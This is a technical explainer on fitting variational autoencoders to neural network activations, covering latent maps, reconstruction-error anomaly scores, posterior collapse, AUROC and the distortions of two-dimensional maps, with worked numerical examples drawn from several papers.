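# Variational autoencoders fitted to model activations: latent maps and anomaly detection by reconstruction error

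## Activations, variational autoencoders and anomaly scores

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a neural network that compresses each item of data into a few numbers and then rebuilds the item from them. Its inventors tried it on images, but it can also be fitted to activations, the numbers that another neural network computes internally while it processes an input. The network under study is called the subject model, and the VAE fitted to its activations is called an activation VAE.

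Activation VAEs have two uses. A plot of the compressed activations gives a latent map, which shows which inputs produce similar activity in the subject model. The VAE's error in reconstructing an activation vector gives an anomaly score, which should be high for activity unlike the VAE's training data. In *Coloring the Black Box*, Pardo, Gutiérrez-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2019) proposed both mapping and anomaly detection for image classifiers, but they expected anomalies to appear as remote points on the map and did not use reconstruction error as the score.

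### Activations in a classifier and in a transformer

A simple classifier turns an input into a category through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and passes every entry of the result through a fixed nonlinear function φ. For an input x the computation runs

h₁ = φ(W₁x + b₁), h₂ = φ(W₂h₁ + b₂), and so on to the output.

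The vectors h₁, h₂ and so on are the hidden layers, and their entries are the activations. Activations change with every input, while weights stay fixed after training. Even in a small network, researchers have to decide which activations to collect. Pardo and colleagues examined a classifier of handwritten digit images that had 12 hidden layers of 200 units each. For each image, they joined all the layers into one vector of 2,400 numbers and used a variant of the VAE to reduce it to a point in the plane. For a second, convolutional classifier, they used only the three fully connected layers near the output.

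That decision is harder in a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one. Every layer contains an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward step, which works on each token separately. Both add their results to the token's vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) defines the stream after layer ℓ as the token's initial vector plus every update from layers 1 to ℓ. A vector taken from the middle of the network therefore includes the updates from all the layers before it.

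The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues point out that it has no privileged basis, meaning that one could rotate the whole space, and the matrices that interact with it, without changing the model's behaviour. Rotation preserves squared distances between vectors, so it is reasonable to train an activation VAE to minimise the squared distance between an activation and its reconstruction.

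*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. A prompt of 100 tokens yields 3,200 residual stream vectors, or about 13 million numbers, and nobody fits a small VAE to all of them at once.

Researchers usually pick a layer by convention. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026), a paper on detecting false statements made by language models, reports that most work uses a fixed layer, often the middle one, or tries a small grid of layers and keeps the best. A detector can also combine several layers. The one in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) read eight of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

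They read each layer at the final token. This is the most common position because attention in these models runs only backwards, so only the last token has access to the entire input. However, according to *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, this position is sensitive to noise at the end of a sequence. In one comparison of positions, the token that held the exact answer worked better. Another option is to pool the vectors of all tokens by taking their mean, or the maximum in each dimension.

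The evidence on pooling is mixed. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) tested detectors for environmental, social and governance content, and found that the last token worked best for the environmental category and max pooling for the other two. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), max pooling did worse than the last token in every case, but the directions tested came from last-token activations, so the result mostly shows that such directions transfer badly to other positions. All of this work concerns detectors for one known property, such as sentiment or falsehood. The layer and position that suit these detectors may not suit a VAE, which has no target property.

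### From principal components to autoencoders

The oldest way to compress such vectors is principal component analysis (PCA). It subtracts the mean of the data, finds the direction along which the data vary most, then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to those already found. Keeping the first k directions reduces each vector to k coordinates. To rebuild a vector, one multiplies each direction by its coordinate, adds up the results and puts the mean back. If the activations have three dimensions, with variances of 9, 4 and 0.5 along the principal directions, keeping the first two directions gives an average squared error of 0.5, the variance along the discarded direction.

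An autoencoder does the same job with neural networks. An encoder maps the vector h to a short code z, and a decoder maps z back to a copy ĥ. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the reconstruction error, which is usually the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖². The space of codes, called the latent space, has fewer dimensions than the data, so the encoder cannot simply copy its input. If both networks are linear, the best autoencoder keeps the same subspace as PCA. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) starts from this known result. Nonlinear layers let an autoencoder follow curved structure that PCA can only approximate with a flat subspace.

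This training does not control where the codes lie. In *Towards an Interpretable Latent Space*, Spinner, Körner and colleagues fitted a plain autoencoder and a VAE to the same images of handwritten digits, with four latent dimensions each. The autoencoder's codes formed large clusters scattered over a wide range, with empty regions between them, while the VAE's codes formed small, adjoining clusters around the origin. But a plain autoencoder with only two latent dimensions reconstructed the images as well as the VAE did with four.

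### The objective of a variational autoencoder

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the VAE. *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models* (Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra, 2014) independently derived the same objective. Both papers list visualisation of high-dimensional data as one of the uses.

The change from a plain autoencoder lies in what the encoder outputs. For each latent dimension it gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, so an input corresponds to a small cloud in latent space. The decoder receives a random point from that cloud:

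z = μ + σ × ε, where ε is noise from a standard normal distribution.

Gradient descent uses the derivatives of the loss with respect to μ and σ, which can't be computed through a direct random draw. Writing the sample this way confines the randomness to ε, so z is an ordinary function of μ and σ and can be differentiated. Kingma and Welling found that one draw per item was enough if the training batches were sufficiently large, for example 100 items each.

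The objective comes from probability theory. Assume that each activation vector h arose in two steps: a latent z came from a standard normal distribution, the prior, and then h came from the decoder's distribution p(h|z). A good model assigns high probability to the observed activations. Computing that probability would require an integral over every possible z, which is out of reach for a neural network, so VAE training raises a lower bound on it:

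log p(h) ≥ E[log p(h|z)] − KL(q(z|h) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z|h) is the encoder's distribution over z given h, E is the average over draws from it, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The right-hand side is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. It is less than log p(h) by the KL divergence between q(z|h) and the true distribution of z given h, so the bound is tight when the encoder is accurate.

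With the sign reversed, the bound becomes a loss with a reconstruction term and a KL term. The KL term has a closed form for normal distributions, summed over the latent dimensions j:

KL = ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − ln σⱼ²)

The KL divergence is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, because the encoder's output then equals the prior and carries no information about the input. For one latent dimension with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, it is ½(1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386), or about 0.82 nats. (A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.) The shifted mean accounts for 0.5 of this and the narrower distribution for the remaining 0.32.

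The reconstruction term depends on the form of the decoder's distribution. Activations are real numbers, and the usual choice is a normal distribution centred on the copy ĥ with the same variance v in each of the D dimensions. Its negative logarithm is

−log p(h|z) = ‖h − ĥ‖² / (2v) + (D/2) ln v + a constant.

So the reconstruction term is the squared error divided by twice the decoder variance, plus a part that depends only on v. Take activations (2, 0, 1) that the decoder returns as (1.8, 0.1, 0.7). The squared error is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.14. At a decoder variance of 1 it adds 0.07 to the loss, and at a variance of 0.01 it adds 7. Combined with the latent dimension from the previous example, and leaving out the constant, the loss comes to:

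| Decoder variance v | Squared error ÷ 2v | (D/2) ln v | KL term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 0.047 | 1.50 | −4.60 | 0.82 | −2.28 |
| 0.01 | 7.00 | −6.91 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

The decoder variance v therefore determines how much the squared error must fall to offset each nat of information in the latent code. At v = 1, using 0.82 nats on a latent dimension lowers the loss only if it cuts the squared error by more than 1.64. At v = 0.01, the cut only has to be more than 0.0164. The middle row uses the best variance for this error. Rybkin, Daniilidis and Levine (2020), in *Simple and Effective VAE Training with Calibrated Decoders*, show that this optimum is the mean squared error per dimension, here 0.14 ÷ 3. In practice, they average it over the training data.

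Many implementations don't set v explicitly. As Rybkin and colleagues observe, a loss made of half the squared error plus the KL term assumes a variance of 1. Other implementations multiply the KL term by a weight β, which has the same effect as setting v to β. (Rybkin and colleagues' text gives β/2, but their formulas give β.) Whether the code sums or averages the squared errors over dimensions also affects v, though less visibly. If it averages them over a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions and adds the full KL term, the loss corresponds to a decoder variance of 2,048.

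### Posterior collapse

A decoder variance that is too large leads to posterior collapse, in which the posterior (the encoder's distribution q(z|h)) stays close to the prior in some latent dimensions whatever the input, and the decoder ignores those dimensions. Lucas and colleagues count a dimension as collapsed if its KL term stays below a small threshold, such as 0.01 nats, for at least 99% of inputs.

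Lucas and colleagues explain the cause most clearly by analysing a VAE with a linear encoder and decoder. At its optimum, such a VAE recovers the principal components themselves, but if v is fixed, it keeps only the components along which the data's variance exceeds v. In the example with variances of 9, 4 and 0.5, a VAE with v = 1 loses the smallest component even if it has a spare latent dimension, and one with v = 5 also loses the middle component. They also proved that, in the linear case, the ELBO adds no bad local optima to those of the exact likelihood. Collapse in that case is therefore due to the probabilistic model, especially a badly chosen variance, rather than to the KL term, which many earlier papers blamed.

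They then trained nonlinear VAEs with 200 latent dimensions on images of handwritten digits, either holding the variance fixed or learning it from a given starting value.

| Decoder variance (fixed, or at the start) | Dimensions collapsed, variance fixed | Dimensions collapsed, variance learned |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.9% | 73.8% |
| 1 | 27.4% | 47.9% |
| 0.1 | 3.3% | 29.3% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 23.0% |
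| 0.001 | 0% | 27.0% |

Learning the variance did not remove the problem. All five runs ended at a variance between about 1.2 and 1.3, yet the share of collapsed dimensions depended on the initial variance. Less collapse is also not always better. The VAE trained at a fixed variance of 0.001 used every dimension but ended with a much worse bound than the one trained at 1, even after the researchers re-tuned its variance. The pattern was less consistent on photographs of faces, where 2.5% of dimensions collapsed at a fixed variance of 1 and 32.7% at 0.1.

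All of this also applies to an activation VAE, and the scale of the activations matters as much as v. Multiplying every activation by ten multiplies the variances by a hundred, so components whose variance was below v can rise above it. If one dimension of a two-dimensional latent map collapses, the map is effectively a line. If every dimension collapses, the decoder can do no better than return the mean activation vector for every input, and the reconstruction error is the squared distance from that mean.

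### Trusted sets and AUROC

Using reconstruction error as an anomaly score requires a trusted set, meaning inputs on which the researcher takes the subject model to behave normally. In their language-model experiments, Keenan and colleagues had 313 trusted prompts and another 4,096 clean ones for fitting the detectors they compared, including a VAE with 32 latent dimensions. The VAE learns to reconstruct activations from such data, and its reconstruction error on each new input is that input's anomaly score.

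An input is off-distribution if it is unlike the data on which the detector was fitted. That data may be much narrower than the subject model's own training data, so an ordinary French sentence is off-distribution for a VAE fitted to activations from English prompts. An input that is merely rare can also get a high score. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) make this point in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* about a related detector for simulated cars, which used a VAE to score camera images rather than activations.

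The standard measure of such a score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. For example, if three normal inputs have reconstruction errors of 0.10, 0.14 and 0.20, and two anomalies have errors of 0.18 and 0.50, the anomaly scores higher in five of the six pairs, and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUROC depends only on the ranking of the scores and involves no alarm threshold. A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms if anomalies are rare.

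An AUROC also depends on how clean the trusted set is. Keenan and colleagues tested this on an image classifier with a backdoor, which is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Their detector, which is not a VAE, checks whether the loss on a new input rises and falls with the loss on trusted inputs under small random changes to the model's weights. When 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger, the AUROC of one version fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Trusted images with a different trigger made almost no difference. A VAE is vulnerable to the same kind of contamination, because training it on activations from inputs with the trigger teaches it to reconstruct those activations.

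## The case for mapping activations with a VAE

A researcher can make a latent map without first choosing a trusted set of normal inputs. They can record a subject model's activations on any collection of inputs, encode them and look at where they fall. The hope is that the network's thousands of units do not vary independently. If inputs of the same kind produce similar activations, and ambiguous inputs produce activations between those of different kinds, two well-chosen coordinates may be enough to show this.

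In 2019, Pardo and colleagues argued for mapping activations with a VAE, which they called "self-introspection". They studied small image classifiers, so the work is now mainly of historical interest, but it contains most of the ideas that later studies of language models take up separately.

### Plots of hidden activity without a VAE

In *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, Rauber, Fadel and colleagues plotted hidden activity with a different tool, dimensionality reduction. One kind of plot shows how the network's representations of different inputs relate to each other, and another shows how its neurons relate to each other. The researchers tested both kinds on three standard image datasets and argued that the plots give network designers useful feedback.

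A common tool for such plots is t-SNE. For each pair of activation vectors i and j, it computes a weight p that is large only if the two are close neighbours. It then gives every vector a position y in the plane and computes a matching weight

qᵢⱼ ∝ 1 / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²).

Gradient descent moves the positions to make the q weights match the p weights as closely as possible, as measured by KL divergence. UMAP, a newer method, links each vector to its nearest neighbours in a graph and arranges the graph in the plane. In their standard forms, both methods adjust the positions of the points directly, so they produce coordinates for the plotted inputs but no formula for computing the coordinates of a new input.

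Activation Atlases, which researchers at Google and OpenAI published in 2019, added pictures to such a plot. They collected activations from about a million images, arranged them with UMAP and divided the plane into a grid. They then averaged the activations in each cell and generated an image that would produce roughly that average in the network. The images show what kind of visual content each region represents. This method gives averages only for cells that contain data, whereas a VAE's decoder gives an activation vector for any point in the plane.

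### From hidden layers to a point in the plane

Pardo and colleagues fitted the VAE to the joined hidden-layer activations of a trained classifier, without changing the classifier's weights. Each image becomes one point on the map. Because the layers are joined, each point represents the network's whole response, so two images that receive the same answer can land in different places if the activations leading to it differ. The VAE is trained only on activations, so any grouping by category on the map comes from the classifier.

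The VAE was of a particular type, the InfoVAE, which Zhao, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoVAE*, had designed to correct two faults of the standard objective. One of them matters a great deal for maps. The usual KL term penalises each code for carrying information about its input. Averaged over the data, the term splits exactly into two parts:

average KL(q(z|h) ‖ p(z)) = I(h; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

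Here I(h; z) is the mutual information between activations and codes, which measures how much one can learn about h from z, and q(z) is the distribution of codes pooled over all inputs. For a useful map, the first part should be large, so that positions carry information about the activations, and the second should be small, so that the points fill a compact region around the origin. The ordinary VAE penalises both parts equally.

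Zhao and colleagues gave each part its own weight. Written as a loss, their objective is

−E[log p(h|z)] + (1 − α) × average KL(q(z|h) ‖ p(z)) + (α + λ − 1) × D(q(z), p(z)),

where D is any suitable measure of the difference between the pooled codes and the prior. Setting α = 0 and λ = 1, with the KL divergence as D, gives back the ordinary VAE. Setting α = 1 removes the KL term for individual inputs, and the only remaining constraint is on the codes as a whole. The loss that Pardo and colleagues used has this second form.

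For D they used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of points through a kernel k, a function that is large when two points are close:

MMD = E[k(p, p′)] − 2E[k(q, p)] + E[k(q, q′)]

Here p and p′ are independent draws from the prior, and q and q′ are independent draws from the pooled codes. The MMD is zero only when the two distributions are the same. A training program can estimate it from a batch of codes and a batch of random normal numbers, without a formula for q(z).

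We can calculate how this differs from the KL term for one latent dimension, codes with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the kernel k(z, z′) = exp(−(z − z′)²/2).

| Where the codes are centred | Average KL term (nats) | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0 | 1.81 | 0.16 |
| Half at −1, half at 1 | 2.31 | 0.04 |
| All at 3 | 6.31 | 1.42 |

Both penalties discourage codes far from the origin. But the KL term is lower when all inputs share one position than when they form two groups, while the MMD is higher. A VAE trained with the MMD can therefore separate kinds of input without increasing the penalty, as long as the codes together are still roughly normally distributed.

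Zhao and colleagues also found that the standard objective can fail in the opposite direction by scattering the codes too widely. They trained VAEs with two latent dimensions on only 500 images of handwritten digits. The pooled codes matched the prior very poorly under the standard objective but almost exactly under the MMD version with λ = 1,000. The standard objective can scatter the codes because a model can gain more in reconstruction by pushing them apart than it loses through the KL term. They proved that, for a dataset of only two items, the codes can diverge to infinity while the bound keeps improving.

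Their results do not all favour the version used for the map. They recommended α = 1 for complex decoders and α = 0 for decoders with a simple distribution, such as the normal distribution usually used for activations. The experiment with 500 images used α = 0. Their proof that the objective leads to the correct distributions also requires α to be below 1. At α = 1, nothing in the loss stops each input's cloud from shrinking to a point, and the model then becomes a plain autoencoder with a constraint on the overall shape of its codes. When they tested how well digits could be classified from the codes, an autoencoder with no constraint did best when the latent space had few dimensions. Constraining the shape of a two-dimensional map may therefore lose some information about categories.

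### Clusters, errors and attacks

Pardo and colleagues applied the method to classifiers for two standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten categories). On both maps, images of the same category formed clusters. The arrangement of the activity depended on the random numbers used to start the classifier's training, so a second classifier trained on the same images could have a quite different map. A cluster's position can therefore be informative only in relation to other points on the same map.

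Misclassified images tended to lie in the fringes between clusters, where the activity was less typical of any category. This is the most useful finding, because the VAE's training used no information about the classifier's mistakes. It suggests that many errors are accompanied by a recognisable internal state, between those that accompany confident answers.

The digit map is better evidence for this than the photograph map, which covered only layers near the output. A classifier's last layers are there to separate the categories, so any working network should have clusters in them. Those clusters are weak evidence about the convolutional layers that do most of the visual processing.

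The researchers then added noise to images, which moved their points on the map away from the clusters where they belonged. They also tried adversarial inputs, which are images with small changes calculated to make the classifier fail. On the map, these inputs traced paths through regions of high estimated error.

The paths show that a map could help detect some attacked images but not others. While an attacked image is in a region of high error, its position is grounds for suspicion. If the attack pushes it further, into the middle of another category's cluster, a defender using only the map couldn't distinguish it from an ordinary member of that category.

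### Predicting errors and sorting units

The error estimates came from a second network, which takes a position on the map and predicts the classifier's error there. Because its input has only two dimensions, one can evaluate it on a fine grid and colour the whole plane by expected error. For a new image, one runs the classifier, encodes the activations and reads off the estimate at the resulting point. Each step is a single pass through a network, so Pardo and colleagues proposed the method for evaluating a classifier in real time.

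The estimator can use only the information that the two coordinates preserve. Suppose 100 test images land in the same small region and the classifier gets 30 of them wrong. An estimator trained on right and wrong answers will give each image an error probability of about 0.3. That is a sensible warning about the region, but it doesn't identify which 30 images are misclassified. The estimator also needs labelled examples to learn which answers were wrong, though the map can be fitted without them.

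The other tool is the decoder, which gives the activations to expect from an input encoded at any point on the map. Pardo and colleagues used it to order hidden units. A layer's units have no natural order, because shuffling them along with their weights doesn't change what the network computes, so a raw plot of their activations looks like noise. Decoding a point in the cluster for the digit 3, for example, gives each unit's expected activation for a 3. Sorting each layer's units by these values puts the units expected to be most active first. Activations from a real image, plotted in the same order, should then follow a smooth slope if the image is a typical 3 and depart from it if the image is damaged.

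The sorting shows which units tend to be active along with an output, but not whether they cause it. Testing that would require changing the units and seeing whether the output changes. The sorting also depends on individual units being meaningful, which is reasonable for a classifier that applies its nonlinear function to each unit separately. A transformer's residual stream has no privileged basis, so the order there would depend on an arbitrary choice of axes.

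### The advantage of an explicit function

Pardo and colleagues claimed that the main advantage of a VAE over t-SNE is that its encoder is an explicit function, so it can place a new input immediately without moving the existing points. The error estimator depends on this because its predictions are tied to positions on the map and would lose their meaning if each new image shifted those positions. The decoder also converts points on the map back into activations.

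In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) set out similar requirements for a different purpose: steering, or changing a language model's behaviour by altering its activations as it runs. Their method maps an activation into a small space, shifts it there and maps it back, so it needs a function that works on unseen activations and has an approximate inverse. They rule out t-SNE and UMAP because, they argue, neither can place new points without rerunning the whole optimisation.

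UMAP's standard software, however, can place new points on a map that has already been fitted, and a parametric version trains a neural network to do this. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) plots activations of GPT-2 and Llama models with PCA and UMAP, and also notes that a fitted reducer can be reused. Parametric versions of t-SNE exist too. The VAE's advantage over these methods is therefore smaller than it was over ordinary t-SNE in 2019.

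| Method | Placing a new input | Returning to activations |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Exact formula | Exact formula, within a flat subspace |
| Kernel PCA | Formula that uses all the training points | Approximate |
| t-SNE, standard form | New optimisation | None |
| UMAP, standard form | Approximate, against the fitted map | Approximate, in some software |
| VAE | One pass through the encoder | One pass through the decoder |

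PCA has both properties and is much simpler, so the case for a VAE also depends on activations having curved structure that a flat subspace misses. *TraNCE* (2025) fits a VAE to activations from one layer of an image classifier and argues that linear methods fail to capture the layer's geometry. It treats the activations at each image location as a separate vector and uses the latent dimensions as a list of visual concepts rather than as coordinates for a plot.

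Raval and colleagues agree that the structure is curved, and they trained VAEs to measure the curvature. For steering, however, they chose kernel PCA, which applies PCA after an implicit nonlinear transformation of the data. They describe it as the most natural choice that meets all their requirements. A VAE would also meet them in principle, so their choice must have depended on more than having an encoder and a decoder.

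A decoder makes it possible to put rebuilt activations back into the subject model and let it continue, which is a demanding test of the compressed representation. *Pixel Auto-Encoder* (2026) is designed around this test. Its encoder turns activations from the middle of a language model into a 32 × 32 pixel picture in 32 colours, which training pushes to resemble images of known concepts. Its decoder rebuilds the activations from the picture and passes them to the next layers. Training has to balance the picture's readability against the language model's performance, and the paper reports both promise and important limitations. A two-dimensional map keeps far less information than such a picture, so it would presumably do worse on the same test.

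### Paths through the layers of a language model

For language models, the nearest equivalent of the 2019 map is in *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025). They compressed the residual stream of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to two dimensions with a plain autoencoder, not a variational one.

Fernando and Guitchounts recorded the residual stream at the last token of passages from a Wikipedia dataset, each 100 to 500 characters long. They recorded it before the attention step and before the feed-forward step in each of the model's 32 layers, which gave 64 vectors of 4,096 numbers per passage. They trained the VAE on roughly 5.4 million vectors. Its encoder narrowed from 4,096 dimensions to 2 over ten layers, each about 43% as wide as the one before.

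They gave the autoencoder each layer's vector as a separate example, whereas Pardo and colleagues joined all layers into one vector. Each passage thus appears as a sequence of 64 points, and connecting them shows how the model's internal state changes from layer to layer. The average path over 1,000 test passages curved at first and then straightened, and the steps between successive layers grew longer.

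Some of this probably reflects the size of the activations. The same study found that activations grow over the layers, and squared error gives large vectors more weight, so an autoencoder trained on all layers together will use its two dimensions mostly for the late layers. The reconstructions fit this explanation, since they captured little of the variance in the early layers, much more in the layers soon after, and slowly increasing amounts from there on. The map therefore represents the activations worst in the curved early part of the path.

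Fernando and Guitchounts tested whether the paths were stable by moving the model's state to other points in the plane and watching where it went. They used PCA instead of the autoencoder for this because they wanted perturbations that were easier to interpret. They laid out a grid of points, usually ten by ten, on the first two principal components, converted each point back to a full activation vector and inserted it into the model at a chosen layer. After changes at layers 7, 15 and 23, the state moved back towards its normal path. It recovered much less well after changes at the first layer or at layer 31.

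Fernando and Guitchounts interpret the recovery as a sign that the model corrects its own errors. The evidence is limited because it comes from a single prompt and each inserted vector contained only the two components. The poor result at layer 31 may only mean that too few layers remained for any correction. They also accept that such large jumps may not show how a model responds to subtler changes.

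These plots are not compared with anything outside the model. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) makes such a comparison, though its map comes from multidimensional scaling (MDS) rather than a VAE. MDS places points so that their distances in the plane match the original distances. The paper maps emotion categories from the activations of two language models and compares the result with a standard psychological chart based on people's ratings of how pleasant and how intense emotion words are. After the map was rotated and rescaled to fit the chart, the match was statistically significant in 36 of the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B and in 17 of the 32 layers of Mistral 7B. The comparison covered only 17 emotions, but a match with human ratings that were not used to make the map supports it more strongly than clusters that look sensible.

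### Variational autoencoders on language-model activations

Two studies from 2026 fitted actual VAEs to language model activations. Both used the latent space for measurement rather than presenting it as a two-dimensional map of the kind made in 2019.

Raval and colleagues used the decoder to measure distances between latent codes. A small step in latent space may change the decoded activations a lot in one place and very little in another. The decoder's derivatives give the rate of change at each point, and integrating that rate along a path gives the path's length in activation space. The geodesic distance between two codes is the length of the shortest path between them, measured this way. Raval and colleagues divided it by the straight-line distance between the codes and called the result the distortion ratio.

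For example, a decoder might map one latent number z to the activations (z, z²), which lie on a parabola. The codes −1 and 1 are 2 apart, but the curve between their decoded points is about 2.96 long, so the ratio is 1.48. Raval and colleagues computed this ratio for 500 random pairs from each of four sets of prompts, on themes such as power-seeking and accepting correction. They averaged over several VAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. Many regions had ratios far above 1, and the four themes differed.

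They conclude that activation spaces are not flat, but the ratio also depends on scale. A decoder that maps z to (3z, 0) is flat and still has a ratio of 3, because its activations are spread three times as widely as its codes. High ratios can therefore come from curvature, the units of the latent space, or both. The method is still useful for maps because it lets readers check how far apart two points on a plot are in the activation space that the decoder has learned, which standard t-SNE does not.

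In *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study the chains of reasoning that language models write before answering. Their work is closer to the purpose of the 2019 work, which was to judge a model's output from the position of its activations. In their data, fewer than 128 principal components, about 3% of the dimensions, accounted for most of the variance in the activations. This supports the idea that a small latent space can hold much of the important information. They took the VAE approach from GeoSteer, a method by Kazama, Shirafuji and Saito (2026) that steers a model towards a learned region of good reasoning. However, they used UMAP to plot good and bad reasoning, which are clearly separated in the plots.

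They trained their VAE on about 7,000 problems in seven fields, including mathematics, law and programming. For each problem, they had the model reason both normally and after a passage with a planted flaw, and they labelled the results as faithful or unfaithful. To score a new chain of reasoning, they encode the activation at its last token and pass the code to several decoders, each of which returns a predicted activation vector and a variance. The score is high when the variances are large or the decoders disagree, which should happen in parts of the latent space with little training data. Like the 2019 error estimator, the score depends only on the code's position, but it comes from the decoders themselves and needs no separate network trained on errors.

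Lv and colleagues combined this score with a second one, which tracks how the model's uncertainty about its answer changes during the reasoning. They tested both on four sets of reasoning problems. Averaged over the four, the AUROCs for telling good reasoning from bad were:

| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own confidence (highest token probability) | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Linear classifier trained on activations | 0.70 | 0.68 |
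| Neural classifier trained on activations (SAPLMA) | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| VAE score alone | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| VAE score and uncertainty score together | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The position of the final activation carries information that the model's stated probabilities do not. On its own, though, the VAE score is only about as good as classifiers trained directly on activations, and a linear classifier is far easier to fit. Results also vary widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. The combined score reached 0.84 for Llama and 0.85 for Qwen on the mathematics problems in MATH, but only 0.60 and 0.54 on the logic questions in LogiQA.

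Lv and colleagues then used the combined score as part of the reward in reinforcement learning, alongside a reward for correct answers. Removing the VAE's part of the score lowered average accuracy from 51.8% to 46.2% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and from 73.9% to 69.4% for one with 4 billion. Giving the combined score too much weight also reduced accuracy.

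## Doubts about what the map shows

The 2019 study by Pardo and colleagues gives a reason not to read a latent map literally. On handwritten digits, their error estimator gave misclassified images estimated errors two to three orders of magnitude higher, on average, than correctly classified ones. It did less well on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Many cats lay among the dogs in the latent map, and vice versa, and some of these misclassified images received a low estimated error.

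The classifier's last layers may have responded to those cats just as they respond to dogs, in which case the map was accurate and the classifier was wrong. Or the activations may have differed, and two coordinates were too few to show it. One can check by finding a misplaced cat's nearest neighbours among the full activation vectors. If they are dogs too, the classifier is at fault. Pardo and colleagues did not report this check, but they did point out that the estimator gave higher errors to the categories that the classifier handled worst, and that their classifier was about 10% less accurate than the best of the time.

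### Many activations at one point

An encoder with two outputs has to send many different activation vectors to the same point. When PCA reduces a 4,096-dimensional residual stream to two dimensions, vectors that differ only along the 4,094 discarded directions coincide on the map. A VAE's encoder can follow curves, but its decoder is also limited. *Geometric instability of out of distribution data across autoencoder architecture* (2022) notes that the outputs of an autoencoder with d latent dimensions fill at most a d-dimensional surface. A two-dimensional map can therefore represent only activations on a single curved sheet.

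In Ning and colleagues' UMAP plots of a LLaMA model, an outlying point from a full stop in a recipe book almost coincided with outlying points from a vertical bar used in formatting. Yet the cosine similarity between the full stop's vector and one of the bars' vectors was only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Among the bars' vectors, it was about 0.9.

This matters less if the activations lie close to the sheet, which can be checked using the VAE's reconstruction error. Suppose the sheet is the plane of the first two coordinates. The vectors (1, 2, 5) and (1, 2, −5) both map to (1, 2), each with a squared reconstruction error of 25. The vector (1, 2, 0.1) also maps there, but with an error of 0.01. Colouring every point by its reconstruction error would show which positions to distrust, but not which other inputs share them.

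### Gaps and distances

In low dimensions, the KL term pulls even separate groups towards the middle of the map, an effect that *Hyperspherical Variational Auto-Encoders* (2018) calls "origin gravity". In *Geometric Autoencoders* (2023), Nazari, Damrich and Hamprecht consider the resulting dense packing poorly suited to visualisation, especially of clustered data.

Matching the codes to the prior can hide a wide gap between groups of activations. Suppose activations vary along one line, with half in a group around −50 and half in a group around 50, each with a standard deviation of 1. If a one-dimensional map keeps their order and its codes match the prior exactly, the lower group must fill all the negative codes and the upper group all the positive ones, with no gap between them.

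| Step on the map | Distance between the activations |
|---|---|
| From −0.3 to −0.1 | 0.69 |
| From −0.1 to 0.1 | 97.2 |

Two steps of equal length on the map differ in length by a factor of about 140 in activation space. *Latent Space Cartography* (2019) makes the general point that a thin boundary between categories in latent space can correspond to a vast empty volume in data space.

Real VAEs seldom match the prior so closely, and the MMD term in the 2019 study penalizes separate groups less than the KL term does. But plain autoencoders, which have no prior, also distort distances. Nazari and colleagues fitted one to points sampled from the Earth's land surface, and on its map North and South America each looked larger than Eurasia and Africa combined. The autoencoder's reconstruction loss was still half that of their corrected version, because the decoder shrank the Americas back to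 their true size. So a low reconstruction error is not evidence that a map is to scale.

The best reply is that one can measure the distortion from the decoder's derivatives, as Raval and colleagues did for distances. Let J be the matrix of these derivatives at a point on the map, and let G = JᵀJ. A small step dz on the map moves the decoded activations a distance of √(dzᵀG dz), and the decoder multiplies the area of a small patch by √(det G). If the decoder sends (z₁, z₂) to (z₁, 10z₂, 0), for example, G has 1 and 100 on its diagonal, and the area of every patch grows tenfold. *Metrics for Deep Generative Models* (2017) recommends plotting this magnification factor for two-dimensional latent spaces. Nazari and colleagues did so for a plain autoencoder's map of handwritten digits, where the digit 2 seemed to take up about as much room as all the others together. The plot showed that the decoder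 contracted the area of the 2s and greatly expanded the crowded area where other digits lay.

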